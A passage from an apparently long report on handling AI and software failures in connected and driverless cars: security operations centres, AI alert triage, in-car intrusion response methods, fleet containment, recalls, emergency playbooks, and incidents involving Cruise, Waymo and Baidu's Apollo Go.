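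It is less clear where a carmaker should report a model error. Auto-ISAC describes its subject as cyber threats, vulnerabilities and incidents, which would cover tampering with a model but not an ordinary error such as misreading a shadow. Some of its members do work on AI. PlusAI, which develops software for driverless lorries, joined in July 2025, according to the news page that carries Shokouhi's *Auto-ISAC Partners with Google Cloud* (2025). But if two carmakers buy the same perception software and one finds the bridge problem, the other will probably have to learn of it from the supplier or a regulator.

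### AI that helps the analysts

Carmakers and vendors are also using AI to sort alerts. Chery's subsidiary Lion Tech tested a language-model agent for its VSOC in Frankfurt in January 2025. According to the company's February announcement, *全球首发!奇瑞聚焦全球汽车安全合规与创新,助力安全运营智能体引领行业新趋势* (2025), the agent draws on a database of about a million security events, closes some low-risk cases by itself, and suggests how to assess and respond to high-risk ones.

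Lion Tech reports that the agent suppresses 96.3% of false alarms, shortens response times by 75% and halves the time needed to close a case. These are the company's own figures. The statement does not give the number of alerts in the test or, more importantly, how many real attacks the agent dismissed.

In the earlier example of a fleet with 200 false alerts and 1.8 real ones a day, suppressing 96.3% of the false alerts would leave about seven a day, and about one in five of the remaining alerts would be real. If the agent also dismissed one real alert in ten, the centre would miss about 66 more attacks a year, but the 96.3% figure would not change.

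Gabriella reports Chery's claim to be the first carmaker to use a large AI model in a VSOC, though vendors had offered such tools earlier. *Cybersecurity firm enlists AI in battle as threats increase* (Clonts, 2024) describes Upstream's Ocean AI, a generative tool that helps analysts at Upstream and at carmakers find patterns and investigate threats. The article gives no measured results. Trompler and Sitar say that AI can cut the number of alerts by up to 80% and the time to detect an attack by up to 70%, and can reduce false alarms to a fifth. They cite no measurements for these figures, and P3 advises companies on this kind of work.

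Better evidence comes from office IT. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) found that adopting Microsoft's Copilot for security work was associated with a drop of about 30% in the average time companies took to resolve an incident. Companies chose whether to adopt the tool, so other differences between adopters and non-adopters may explain part of the drop. Faster decisions are also not necessarily more accurate. Still, the study cites an estimate that as many as 67% of security incidents go unresolved, so saving analysts' time could let them examine cases they would otherwise ignore.

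Trompler and Sitar would let AI recommend steps such as stopping an update or isolating an ECU, but require people to approve them. When a model's confidence is low, it should fall back on cautious thresholds or pass the case to an analyst. They also propose a board to approve the centre's AI models, with members from security, data science, legal and compliance. A carmaker should add a field-safety engineer, because a model that has learned to treat odd braking as noise would hide the cases that engineer needs to see.

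Filtering can also start in the car. VicOne's in-car software reports only high-confidence alerts, which saves data and analysts' time. But an attack that produces only a weak signal in each of 500 cars would then go unreported, even though 500 weak signals at once would stand out to an analyst. If each car also sent a daily count of the alerts it held back, analysts could spot the pattern, and the count would take only a few bytes.

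### What a wrongly closed alert costs

If an analyst or an AI agent closes the braking alert as a false alarm, all 200,000 cars will have the update within about ten days. Each day, they will then drive a total of 7 million km and make about 84 extra hard stops. If one in 1,000 of those stops leads to a rear-end collision, an extra collision will happen every 12 days until someone reopens the case. Keeping the alert open takes perhaps a day of an engineer's time.

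Human review catches common errors more easily than rare ones. Suppose an agent closes 1,000 alerts a week, ten of them wrongly, and analysts recheck 50 at random. They have about a 40% chance of finding at least one mistake in a week, and about 87% in four weeks. If the agent makes only one mistake a week, the weekly chance falls to 5%, and the analysts would need about 14 weeks for an even chance of finding one.

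Reviewers can improve these odds by checking more of the cases where a mistake could injure someone. They should also see the original evidence and form their own view before reading the agent's conclusion. A reviewer who sees only the summary "no security event, vehicle operating normally" would probably approve closing the braking alert, because both statements could be true.

Reviewers can examine only the alerts that the car sends. The centre should keep these alerts searchable after they are closed and compare them with later evidence. If three owners complain about the same bridge two weeks later, the software should automatically reopen the braking case and send it to someone other than the person who closed it.

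## Containing a failure in cars already on the road

A carmaker can limit the harm from a failure before it knows the cause. Häckel and colleagues concluded from their prototype that a combined response works best. The car first switches to a restricted but safe mode, which they call containment. Experts then investigate and remove the threat, and an update restores normal operation. Containment can take less than a second, but investigation may take days or weeks, and testing and certifying a complex update can take months.

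People have the least evidence about the cause when the fastest measures take effect, so those measures should be the easiest to reverse.

### In the car, within seconds

Nobody at the carmaker has time to authorise a measure that must work within a second. Engineers have to approve it before the car goes on sale, and specify the speeds and situations in which the car may use it.

*Handing control to the driver* requires a clear warning and a driver who is paying attention, so it cannot work in a driverless car. The driver can also take over too late. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) reports 360 simulations for each of several reaction times, with the driver as the only protection. When an attack falsified the steering path, a driver who reacted after 1 second prevented 78% of accidents, and one who took 3.5 seconds prevented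 40%. When it falsified the distance to the car ahead, the figures were 53% and 42%. The researchers also call for better coordination between safety mechanisms, which can conflict. For example, a driver who swerves around an obstacle may have to steer against the lane-keeping system.

*Limiting speed or a function* keeps the car moving with less risk. Slowing from 120 to 80 km/h cuts the braking distance by more than half. The car needs a reliable speed reading and working control of the motor and brakes. But a car that suddenly slows in the fast lane may be hit from behind.

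*Isolating a component* stops an attack or fault from spreading. It requires a network that can block individual connections, and a substitute for any function that other systems depend on. In the prototype, the network controller stopped an attack on a camera's video stream by deleting the stream's route, which also cut off the picture. If driving software had needed that camera, deleting the route would have created a new hazard.

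*Reaching a minimal-risk condition* is the most drastic of these measures. The car needs enough working sensors, steering and braking to find a safe place and get there. If it stops in its lane on a motorway instead, it may cause a collision.

### Where the time went in the 2023 prototype

In safety engineering, the fault-tolerant time interval is the time between a fault and the resulting hazard. It ranges from a few milliseconds to several seconds, depending on the function, and a countermeasure has to take effect within that time. Häckel and colleagues checked whether their countermeasure was fast enough by flooding the video stream with data and timing the response in five series of tests.

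When the car dealt with the attack alone, the response took 290 milliseconds on average. Detection took 163 milliseconds and blocking the route took 15. Delays between the components accounted for most of the rest. The response through the cloud took 2.4 seconds on average, but only 0.38 seconds of that was the exchange with the cloud server. Moving the affected application to another computer in the car took 1.43 seconds.

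The two totals therefore differ in the countermeasure used as well as in where the decision was made. Blocking a route only stops the traffic, whereas moving the application also lets the service resume. Adding up the component times suggests a cloud response that only blocked the route would have taken about 0.7 seconds. The larger delay in central response comes from people having to read the logs.

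The ability to move applications also has drawbacks. The software that managed the applications took two to four minutes to settle after start-up, and a driver could be on a main road by then. In the more demanding test, it used up to half of a computer's processing capacity.

### How REACT chooses a response

In the prototype, engineers had configured the countermeasure beforehand. Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues (2024), in *REACT*, went further and had the car choose from 33 possible responses, without waiting for a VSOC. The method works as follows:

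1. The car's intrusion detection system reports where the attack came from, which component it affects and what it has done. REACT distinguishes five results: altered information, altered timing, disclosed information, an unavailable system and altered behaviour.
2. REACT calculates the impact of the attack, I = w_S·S + w_F·F + w_O·O + w_P·P + w_E·E. The letters stand for safety, financial, operational and privacy harm, and for the environment. Each gets a score of 0, 1, 10 or 100, and each w is a weight. In the prototype, E depends only on speed, from 0 below 30 km/h to 100 at 75 km/h and above.
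3. It lists the responses that suit the result, such as restarting a device, using a second sensor or entering a safe mode.
4. Each response has a benefit, b = w_S·S + w_F·F + w_O·O + w_P·P, which scores how much it helps in the first four areas. It also has a cost, c = w_A·A + w_Perf·Perf, which scores the loss of availability and performance.
5. REACT picks the response with the highest benefit among those whose cost is below I.
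6. It checks whether the response is possible. If there is no second sensor, for example, it removes that option and picks again. "No action" is always possible, so the search cannot go on forever.
7. After the response, the detection system checks whether the attack has stopped. If it has not, REACT lowers the response's benefit scores by one level, for example from 100 to 10, and starts again. If it has, REACT varies the weights at random by up to 20%, so that attackers cannot easily predict the next response.

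The researchers compared this rule with two others, one that picks the response with the lowest cost and one that uses a weighted average of cost and benefit. They ran all three on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer with a processor similar to the more powerful chips in cars. In one scenario, a manipulated camera image affected the acceleration of a car travelling at 70 km/h. In the other, a parked car's infotainment system leaked data.

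Even the slowest rule took only about 30 milliseconds on average to select a response, and none used more than about 19 megabytes of memory. The highest-benefit rule did best. The lowest-cost rule kept selecting the same response after it had failed, and the weighted average sometimes selected a response whose cost exceeded the attack's impact.

These results show that a car could choose a response quickly, but not that it would choose well. Experts assign the initial scores, and the researchers judged the choices by the same scores. They also assumed that the detection system raises no false alarms, and they did not build the software to carry out the responses.

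The treatment of speed is a more specific weakness. In the camera scenario, the impact rose from 200 for a stationary car to 300 at 100 km/h, but the response selected under each rule stayed the same. The researchers attributed this to the impact already being high. But under the highest-benefit rule, a higher speed can only raise the limit on cost, which allows more disruptive responses when they are most dangerous. When the researchers told REACT that every response had failed, its later proposals included shutting down the acceleration-control process in the car travelling at 70 km/h. A carmaker could prevent this by adding a maximum speed to the conditions in step 6.

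Later work has made the response gradual. In *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026) cite REACT and propose RAIL, which scores three warning signs from 0 to 1: a mismatch between planned and actual steering, a short time to collision, and unusual lidar data. RAIL combines the scores r as 1 − Π(1 − w·r), with weights w of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 give a combined risk of about 0.44, which is above the threshold of 0.3.

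RAIL then mixes the driving model's command, a, with a safer one, ã, such as a lower speed. The car carries out (1 − α)·a + α·ã, where α rises with the risk. A human can still take over. With RAIL, simulated attacks that injected false steering and acceleration commands caused a collision or drove the car off the road in 34% of runs, compared with 65% for the best earlier method that also involved a human. For attacks that added fake lidar obstacles, the figures were 11% and 20%.

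RAIL drove poorly in simulation even without an attack, averaging 0.75 collisions or lane departures per run, compared with 0.03 for a human expert. The relative improvement is encouraging, but it is far from evidence that the system is ready for the road.

### From the cloud, within minutes or hours

The table shows what the main central measures need and how they can go wrong. The division of authority is a suggestion.

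| Measure | What it needs | Who authorises it | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a service, such as unlocking by app | Control of the server | Duty lead for one account; executive on call for the whole service | Owners without another key cannot get into their cars |
| Revoke a cryptographic key that cars use to recognise genuine commands | A list of everything that relies on the key, and a replacement | Executive on call, on the PSIRT's advice | Cars may reject genuine commands, including the update that would fix the problem |
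| Switch off a feature | A remote switch that engineers built in before sale | Safety board or executive on call | A driver loses the function while moving, or relies on it without knowing it is off |
| Restrict an area or type of weather | Reliable location, map and weather data | Safety board or executive on call | Cars already inside the area may stop or hand over suddenly |
| Ground a fleet | Contact with every car, and places to park | Executive on call | Passengers are stranded and parked cars block roads |

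The crash in which a Lynk & Co car lost its headlights on a motorway shows why a command to disable a function should not always take effect at once. For most features, the car can apply the command once it is parked, then display what has changed. If the function itself is dangerous, the car should warn the driver and gradually reduce the support that function provides.

Central commands also miss cars without a signal. If 95% of a fleet of 200,000 connects on the first day, 10,000 cars remain unprotected. The carmaker therefore has to keep sending the command and count the cars that confirm it. An offline car may also still accept a key that the carmaker has revoked.

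Switching off a feature can do more harm than the fault. In the braking example, the 10,000 cars with the faulty update drive a total of 350,000 km a day and make about 11 unexplained hard stops a day. If one stop in 1,000 leads to a collision, the fault causes about one collision every 90 days. If automatic braking also prevents one collision per 2 million km, switching it off in those cars would cause an extra collision about every six days. It is therefore better to pause the update and leave the feature on until the old model can be restored.

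A company that owns the cars can quickly restrict where their system operates. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down, but still drove into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes that same day to keep all 3,791 affected vehicles away from faster roads at risk of flooding. It decided on a recall four days later and was still developing the final fix in May. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo has also taken its cars off freeways because of problems with closed lanes.

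A maker of private cars can restrict its driving software in the same way, but it can hardly order owners off a road. Grounding cars is also practical mainly for robotaxi companies such as Motional, which has a grounding policy.

### Whether the car or the centre should respond

Hamad and Steinhorst (2023) argue in *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* that a central team cannot respond in near-real time. A car may have no signal, or an attacker may have cut its connection, and a large fleet sends more data than a centre can process quickly. *REACT* cites a warning from the EU's cybersecurity agency that the response to a serious attack could take days or weeks. Leaving a compromised component running for that long is dangerous, but switching it off can't safely solve the problem if the car needs it.

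One problem with automatic responses in the car is false alarms. During eight hours of normal operation, one of the two anomaly detectors in the 2023 prototype raised seven false alarms on just two data streams. At that rate, a million cars that each drove for an hour a day and acted on every alarm would take about 875,000 wrong actions a day. Häckel and colleagues considered even one wrongly disabled function a month unacceptable to customers, and concluded that avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every sign of an attack.

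Requiring both detectors to agree before the car acts would help. The prototype's second detector raised no false alarms in those eight hours, so a car that waited for both would have taken no wrong action. During the simulated attack, one detector missed the attack in about a quarter of the tenth-of-a-second intervals it checked and the other missed it in 5%, so both would still have raised an alarm quickly. But the attack was a crude flood of data, and a subtle one might trigger only one detector.

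A car also lacks information about the rest of the fleet. If a routine update makes 10,000 cars send an unfamiliar message, each might isolate the same component, causing a mass breakdown that a VSOC could have prevented by checking the update schedule. An attacker could also provoke the response by imitating an attack on a camera so that the car disconnects it. REACT's random variation makes such an attack harder to plan, but it also makes the car's behaviour harder for safety engineers to test.

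The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hamad and Steinhorst want onboard response to be one layer of a system that includes the central team, and Häckel and colleagues propose a similar arrangement. A sensible division would let the car take reversible measures for the current trip and leave lasting or fleet-wide ones to people. The centre could also suspend an automatic response if hundreds of cars used it at once. That would limit the damage from a false alarm, but in a real mass attack it would remove a defence until someone had checked the alarm.

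Neither intrusion response nor runtime monitoring fully handles AI failures that occur without an attack. If a car brakes for a bridge's shadow, REACT has no intrusion to respond to. Runtime monitors might detect the error, but their false-alarm rates make a small, temporary reduction in speed easier to justify than an emergency stop.

### Fixes that take days or longer

An *over-the-air fix* needs a diagnosis, new software, tests and the approval checks that UN Regulation 156 requires. The safety board should authorise the fix if it changes how the car drives. A private car normally has to be parked during installation, and the owner may postpone the update. Hamad and Steinhorst point out that many simple devices cannot receive updates by radio, so the owner has to take the car to a workshop. The main risks are a failed installation and a new fault in the corrected software.

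*Returning to the previous model* avoids writing new software. The duty lead could prepare the change, but the safety board should approve it, because the old version has faults too. In the braking example, it would cut unexplained stops in the 10,000 cars from about 11 a day to seven. This works only if the carmaker has kept the old model and checked that it still works with the current maps, sensor settings and other software.

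Cars often reject older software to keep out attackers, so a carmaker that wants to restore an earlier driving model may have to package it as a new release with a higher version number. If the faulty update also closed a security hole, restoring the whole previous package would reopen it. Carmakers can avoid this by releasing the driving model separately from security fixes. Switching a voice assistant on a server back to an earlier model can take minutes if the model's supplier still offers it.

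A *recall* is a legal process to correct a safety defect, and the remedy may be an update. The company's safety board usually decides on it, though a regulator can also demand one. For private cars, the company has to contact the owners, and some never respond. A recall can also come long after the repair. On 26 December 2024, Waymo finished updating its fleet to reduce collisions with gates and chains, but it did not decide on the recall until 1 May 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*.

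### Why an AI model is harder to repair

In ordinary code, an engineer can often find the faulty rule, change it and trace which other functions use it. A neural network has no separate rule for bridge shadows. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers, and retraining changes many of them at once. A model retrained to ignore dark bands under bridges might also become slower to recognise a dark lorry broken down there.

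Engineers therefore run regression tests, which check that the new model still handles situations the old one got right. They cannot rely on the total score. Suppose the old model fails 100 of 10,000 recorded scenes and the new one fails 90, which may mean that it corrected 50 errors and introduced 40. If those 40 errors involve pedestrians at night, the carmaker should not release the new model.

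The engineers also need to test the retrained model on bridge recordings that they did not use for retraining. The 15 recordings in the braking case came from nine towns, so the engineers could train on recordings from six towns and test on those from the other three. If they tested on the same bridges, the model might pass only because it had learned to recognise them.

A faster alternative is to add a rule in ordinary code. For example, a rule could allow hard braking near a mapped bridge only if the radar confirms an obstacle. Engineers can easily inspect and remove such rules, but this one would prevent necessary braking whenever the radar missed a real lorry near a bridge.

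Even after these tests, the carmaker should release the model in stages. Suppose 2,000 cars receive it first and drive 490,000 km in a week. At the old rate of two unexplained stops per 100,000 km, the carmaker would expect about ten stops. An alarm set at 18 stops would go off by chance about once in 85 such weeks. It would almost certainly detect a model that tripled the rate, but it would detect one as bad as the faulty update, with 3.2 stops per 100,000 km, only about three times in ten. The first stage mainly protects against large errors, so the company has to keep counting stops as more cars receive the model.

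### A recall for passing school buses

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the driving software in 3,067 robotaxis. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

The fault shows how a change in one part of driving software can affect another. Waymo's cars already had a feature to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes treated a waiting robotaxi as blocking the bus and needing to move. This dangerous behaviour appeared only with the new predictions.

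| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since first known case |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Field monitoring records a car passing a bus | 0 |
| 30 October | Field Safety Committee approves an urgent fix outside the normal release schedule | 38 |
| 5 November | Staged release of the fix begins | 44 |
| 17 November | All affected cars have the fix | 56 |
| 2 December | Safety Board decides on a recall | 71 |
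| 10 December | Waymo submits the recall report | 79 |

Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. Most of the 56 days passed before anyone approved the fix, and the release took 12 days. Waymo owned all the cars and did not have to wait for owners to accept the update, so a maker of private cars would probably have taken longer.

The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had. The recall report lists no such restriction. Such a restriction would have been harder to design than the one for flooded roads, because school buses stop all over a city, but limiting the hours would have reduced encounters with them while engineers worked on the fix.

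Waymo said the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, but the district reported five more incidents in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The immediate cause of another incident, in January 2026, was a remote assistant's error. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, the car stopped correctly and sent a query to an assistant in Michigan about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

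In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. But citations depend on someone noticing and reporting the car, and also vary with the size of the fleet and the school calendar. Comparing violations per 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses before and after the update would be a better test of whether the fix worked.

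## Emergency plans for AI failures and how they have worked

In the braking case, the carmaker could pause the update and spend days comparing evidence. It would have far less time if a hundred driverless cars stopped in traffic with passengers inside. An emergency plan settles questions in advance, such as who may stop the service and who calls the police, so that staff don't have to argue about them in the first minutes.

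### What an emergency plan adds

A plan begins with a few scenarios, because the right first step depends on what has gone wrong. An order to halt the whole fleet would help if cars were running red lights, but it would make things worse if cars had stopped in live lanes and the company needed people to move them. The company should also prepare for a crash with serious injuries, and for an intruder who can send commands to the cars.

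The plan names a person on duty and a deputy, either of whom may stop the service without first proving the cause. Restarting should be harder than stopping, because the pressure to resume grows with every hour of lost fares. The company should therefore write its restart conditions before any emergency, and more than one person should confirm that it has met them.

Police and fire crews need a staffed telephone line and instructions for approaching a car, switching off its driving system and moving it. Several regulators may want an account of the same event on the same day, so the company should keep one record of what it has told each of them, because an honest but incomplete account can later look like concealment.

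Staff also have to save evidence before it disappears, by stopping automatic deletion and copying the sensor data, server logs, software versions and messages between the cars and remote assistants. The recordings should continue well after a crash, because the car may do further harm.

Drills show whether people can carry out the plan. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) recommends regular tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through past incidents and near misses, and reviews after an emergency that look for failures without blaming individuals. The paper is about catastrophic risk from the most capable AI models, but both practices would suit a carmaker. The company also needs a live drill with real telephone calls, because a tabletop exercise will not reveal that too few people answer the emergency line.

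### A model playbook

The playbook below is hypothetical. It assumes a robotaxi company with 1,000 cars in one city, and an alarm that goes off when ten cars make unplanned stops of more than two minutes within the same five minutes. If each car normally makes such a stop once every 50 hours, the fleet would have about 20 an hour, and ten would occur in one five-minute period by chance about once a year. A storm or a football match could cause clusters more often, so when the alarm goes off, staff should check the fleet rather than have it grounded automatically.

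| Time after the alarm | Action | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Open one case; check whether the stopped cars share a place, software version or server | Remote-operations lead |
| 2 minutes | Stop assigning new trips; let cars that are driving normally continue | Remote-operations lead, without further approval |
| 5 minutes | Call the police and fire control rooms with the number of cars and their locations | Emergency liaison |
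| 5 minutes | Tell passengers whether to stay inside or get out | Customer-support lead |
| 10 minutes | Decide whether to restrict an area, send cars to depots or ground the fleet | Executive on call |
| 15 minutes | Send crews, first to cars on fast roads, rail tracks and emergency routes | Field-operations lead |
| 15 minutes | Suspend data deletion; look for signs of an intruder | Evidence officer; VSOC |
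| 30 minutes | Publish what has happened and what passengers should do; state that the cause is unknown | Communications lead, after the evidence officer has checked the facts |
| 2 hours | Brief regulators, including on anything that reflects badly on the company | Regulatory lead |
| 24 hours | Send regulators a written account and correct earlier mistakes | Regulatory lead |
| Before restart | Confirm that a fix or a restriction prevents a repeat; restart with a small part of the fleet | Safety board, with security and field-safety staff |

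The plan must not depend on the system that has failed. If the cars have lost contact with the server, an order to pull over will not reach them, so crews have to go out. Suppose 100 cars need a visit and each takes a crew 20 minutes, including the journey. Ten crews would need three hours and 20 minutes, and clearing the roads within an hour would take 34 crews. Few companies will keep that many on duty, so an agreement that lets police move the cars may help more than hiring more crews.

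If the VSOC suspects an intruder, the executive has a harder choice, because the attacker may control the channel that carries the order to stop. The company then needs a second way to authenticate commands, or has to cut the connection and rely on the cars to stop safely by themselves.

### What companies and governments have published

Motional's 2026 self-assessment gives one of the more detailed company accounts. Its "Grounding, Ungrounding, and Pause Policy" lists reasons to suspend or restrict operations, including natural disasters, poor connectivity, regulatory action, incidents on the road and suspected software failures. Motional can ground one car, part of the fleet or a wider operation. Cars return to service only after the company has evaluated the problem, put mitigations in place and authorised their return.

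Any Motional employee can file a "Red Button" report to suggest stopping operations. Staff in driverless and safety-critical roles must complete incident-response training before certification, and have quick reference guides for live events. The car is designed to preserve its data after a significant fault and not to drive itself again until someone has cleared it.

Motional publishes no time limits for these steps and does not say which role decides to ground the fleet. Its Safety Review Board makes go/no-go decisions on software releases and deployments, but the company does not say whether a night-shift manager may ground the fleet without the board. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a grounding would take minutes or hours.

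Motional (2026) has a separate *First Responder Interaction Plan* for police and fire crews in Nevada. Their first point of contact is an employee in the front seat or in a car following directly behind. That should work well for a small service, but a company could hardly have a car follow each of 1,000 robotaxis.

California's rules set firmer requirements. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Article 3.8 of the regulations, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, covers commercial services. It requires an operator of driverless cars to continuously monitor each car and its communication link, using a redundant network. The operator must also describe what its staff will do when a car reaches a minimal-risk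 condition, including after a network failure.

Since 1 July 2026, operators have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds whenever their cars are on public roads. The person who answers must know the car's situation. The operator's plan for first responders must explain how to recognise, approach, immobilise and move a car, and how to disconnect its power.

Emergency officials can also order cars out of an area electronically. Inside Global Tech explains that the operator has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave and avoid the area. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* makes clear that the duty is to issue the direction. A car that has stalled or lost its connection may still be there after two minutes.

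The DMV also gained more options. Under the 2018 rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now also limit the number of cars and the hours, roads or weather conditions in which they operate, or require a person in the car. To have a restriction lifted, the operator submits data on how it has corrected the problem. These measures should make it easier for the DMV to act early, when the evidence would not justify closing a whole service.

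Some of the reporting rules are weaker. Police can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a danger of injury. But the police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department may not notice if the company fails to do so. Companies must report hard braking on faster roads only while they are testing. If a fleet with a deployment permit started braking for bridge shadows, the company would not have to report it under that rule.

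China's closest official text on AI emergencies covers generative AI services, not driving. *Guidelines for Responding to Security Emergencies in Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* is part of a series of practical guides on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, consulted on a draft in December 2024. China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) gives the issue date as 15 September 2025, and MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that TC260 made the text public on 22 September.

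The committee sorts incidents into ten categories, including harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks, and into four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues describe the committee's four phases, in which a company prepares for emergencies, watches for early signs of one, limits the harm and then reviews its response. The committee also recommends automated, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

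This guidance could help a carmaker whose voice assistant starts giving out private data, but it fits less well when an assistant switches off the headlights. Its severity criteria include the importance of the service and its data and the size of business losses, whereas the danger in the headlight case depended on the car's speed and the darkness. A carmaker that adopts the scheme should add physical injury as a separate criterion that is enough to raise an incident to the top level. XPENG says it has an emergency response for AI but does not publish the levels it uses.

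### Cruise, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), according to the California State Assembly. The software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull out of traffic, which would have been a sensible response to most minor collisions.

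The Cruise car detected a collision at once but did not detect that someone was underneath it. A security centre would have found nothing, because nobody had attacked the car. The evidence that someone was there was in the camera recordings, and Cruise's staff had seen it by the next morning.

Cruise met regulators on 3 October. The DMV later said that Cruise had not shown it the part of the video with the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video in several meetings, but that connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing all of it. The staff did not mention the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it before the meeting with the DMV.

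The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars in November to change how they respond after a collision. It never regained its California driverless permit, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi business.

A software error caused the additional injuries, but poor disclosure was a major reason the service ended. Cruise could have corrected the software within weeks, but regulators could not quickly regain confidence in what the company told them. A written statement that the car had dragged the pedestrian would have avoided the problem with the video. The model playbook therefore has staff brief regulators on unfavourable facts and then confirm the account in writing.

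California's evidence rule might not have helped. The state requires a recorder that stores sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and operators must keep the data for three years. The dragging happened after the collision, so a company that saved only the required period could comply and still lose the most important part of the recording.

The DMV and Cruise had already agreed in August 2023 to halve Cruise's fleet, after its cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine. The reduction was voluntary because the DMV could not yet impose one.

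### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

A power cut on 20 December 2025 switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, which adds up to at least 53 hours of standing still.

Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut caused so many requests at once that staff could not answer them quickly. Asking for help can stop much of a fleet when hundreds of lights fail, although it is reasonable when only one does.

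An example with invented figures shows how this happens. Suppose each of 800 cars reaches a dark junction every five minutes and asks for help half of the time, making 80 requests a minute. If each request takes 30 seconds to answer, 20 assistants can answer 40 a minute. The queue grows until about half of the fleet is standing still and each car waits around ten minutes for help. If the cars asked at only one junction in ten, there would be 16 requests a minute and hardly any queue.

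This growing queue, which Waymo's remote-operations staff could see, was probably the first signal. A VSOC would have found no intrusion, though a centre that also monitored the load on remote services might have noticed the increase. The city learned of the problem from conditions on its streets. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the company remove the cars. Waymo paused its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

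The main fault was in Waymo's emergency plan. The software did roughly what its designers intended, but Waymo had not arranged enough help for a citywide power cut or a quick enough way to take cars off the road. It has since updated the software to handle blackouts better. Waymo handled disclosure better than Cruise did, explaining the failure publicly within days.

California's 30-second rule now addresses the telephone problem, but it does not limit how long a car may wait for its own remote assistant. The new reports on immobilised cars may also miss many of these waits, because they cover only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then continues after an assistant answers does not appear to qualify. When a car does qualify, the report must include whether several vehicles from the same company were immobilised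 at once, which would at least reveal a fleet-wide failure.

### Wuhan, March 2026

The clearest case of a whole fleet failing at once happened in Wuhan, China, where robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped across the city. At least 100 cars were affected, according to a traffic officer in a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

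| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March, 8:57 p.m. | Police begin to receive reports of cars blocking roads |
| Later that evening | Traffic authorities and Apollo Go staff go to the scene; some passengers wait up to two hours |
| Early on 1 April | Police report no injuries and a suspected system failure |
| By 2 April | Apollo Go has announced a citywide suspension and begun a gradual restart |
| Later in April | The central government suspends new permits for level 4 cars |

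Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) gives the time of the first calls, which shows when the public noticed the problem. Baidu's servers may have registered it earlier. The company's customer service was no help to callers. According to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, a representative said they knew nothing of a widespread failure and could look into the matter only with a vehicle number. With an emergency plan, the company could have given its telephone staff a short statement within minutes.

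*More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (The Next Web, 2026) describes some cars standing in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. GDN Online reports that the doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stalled cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

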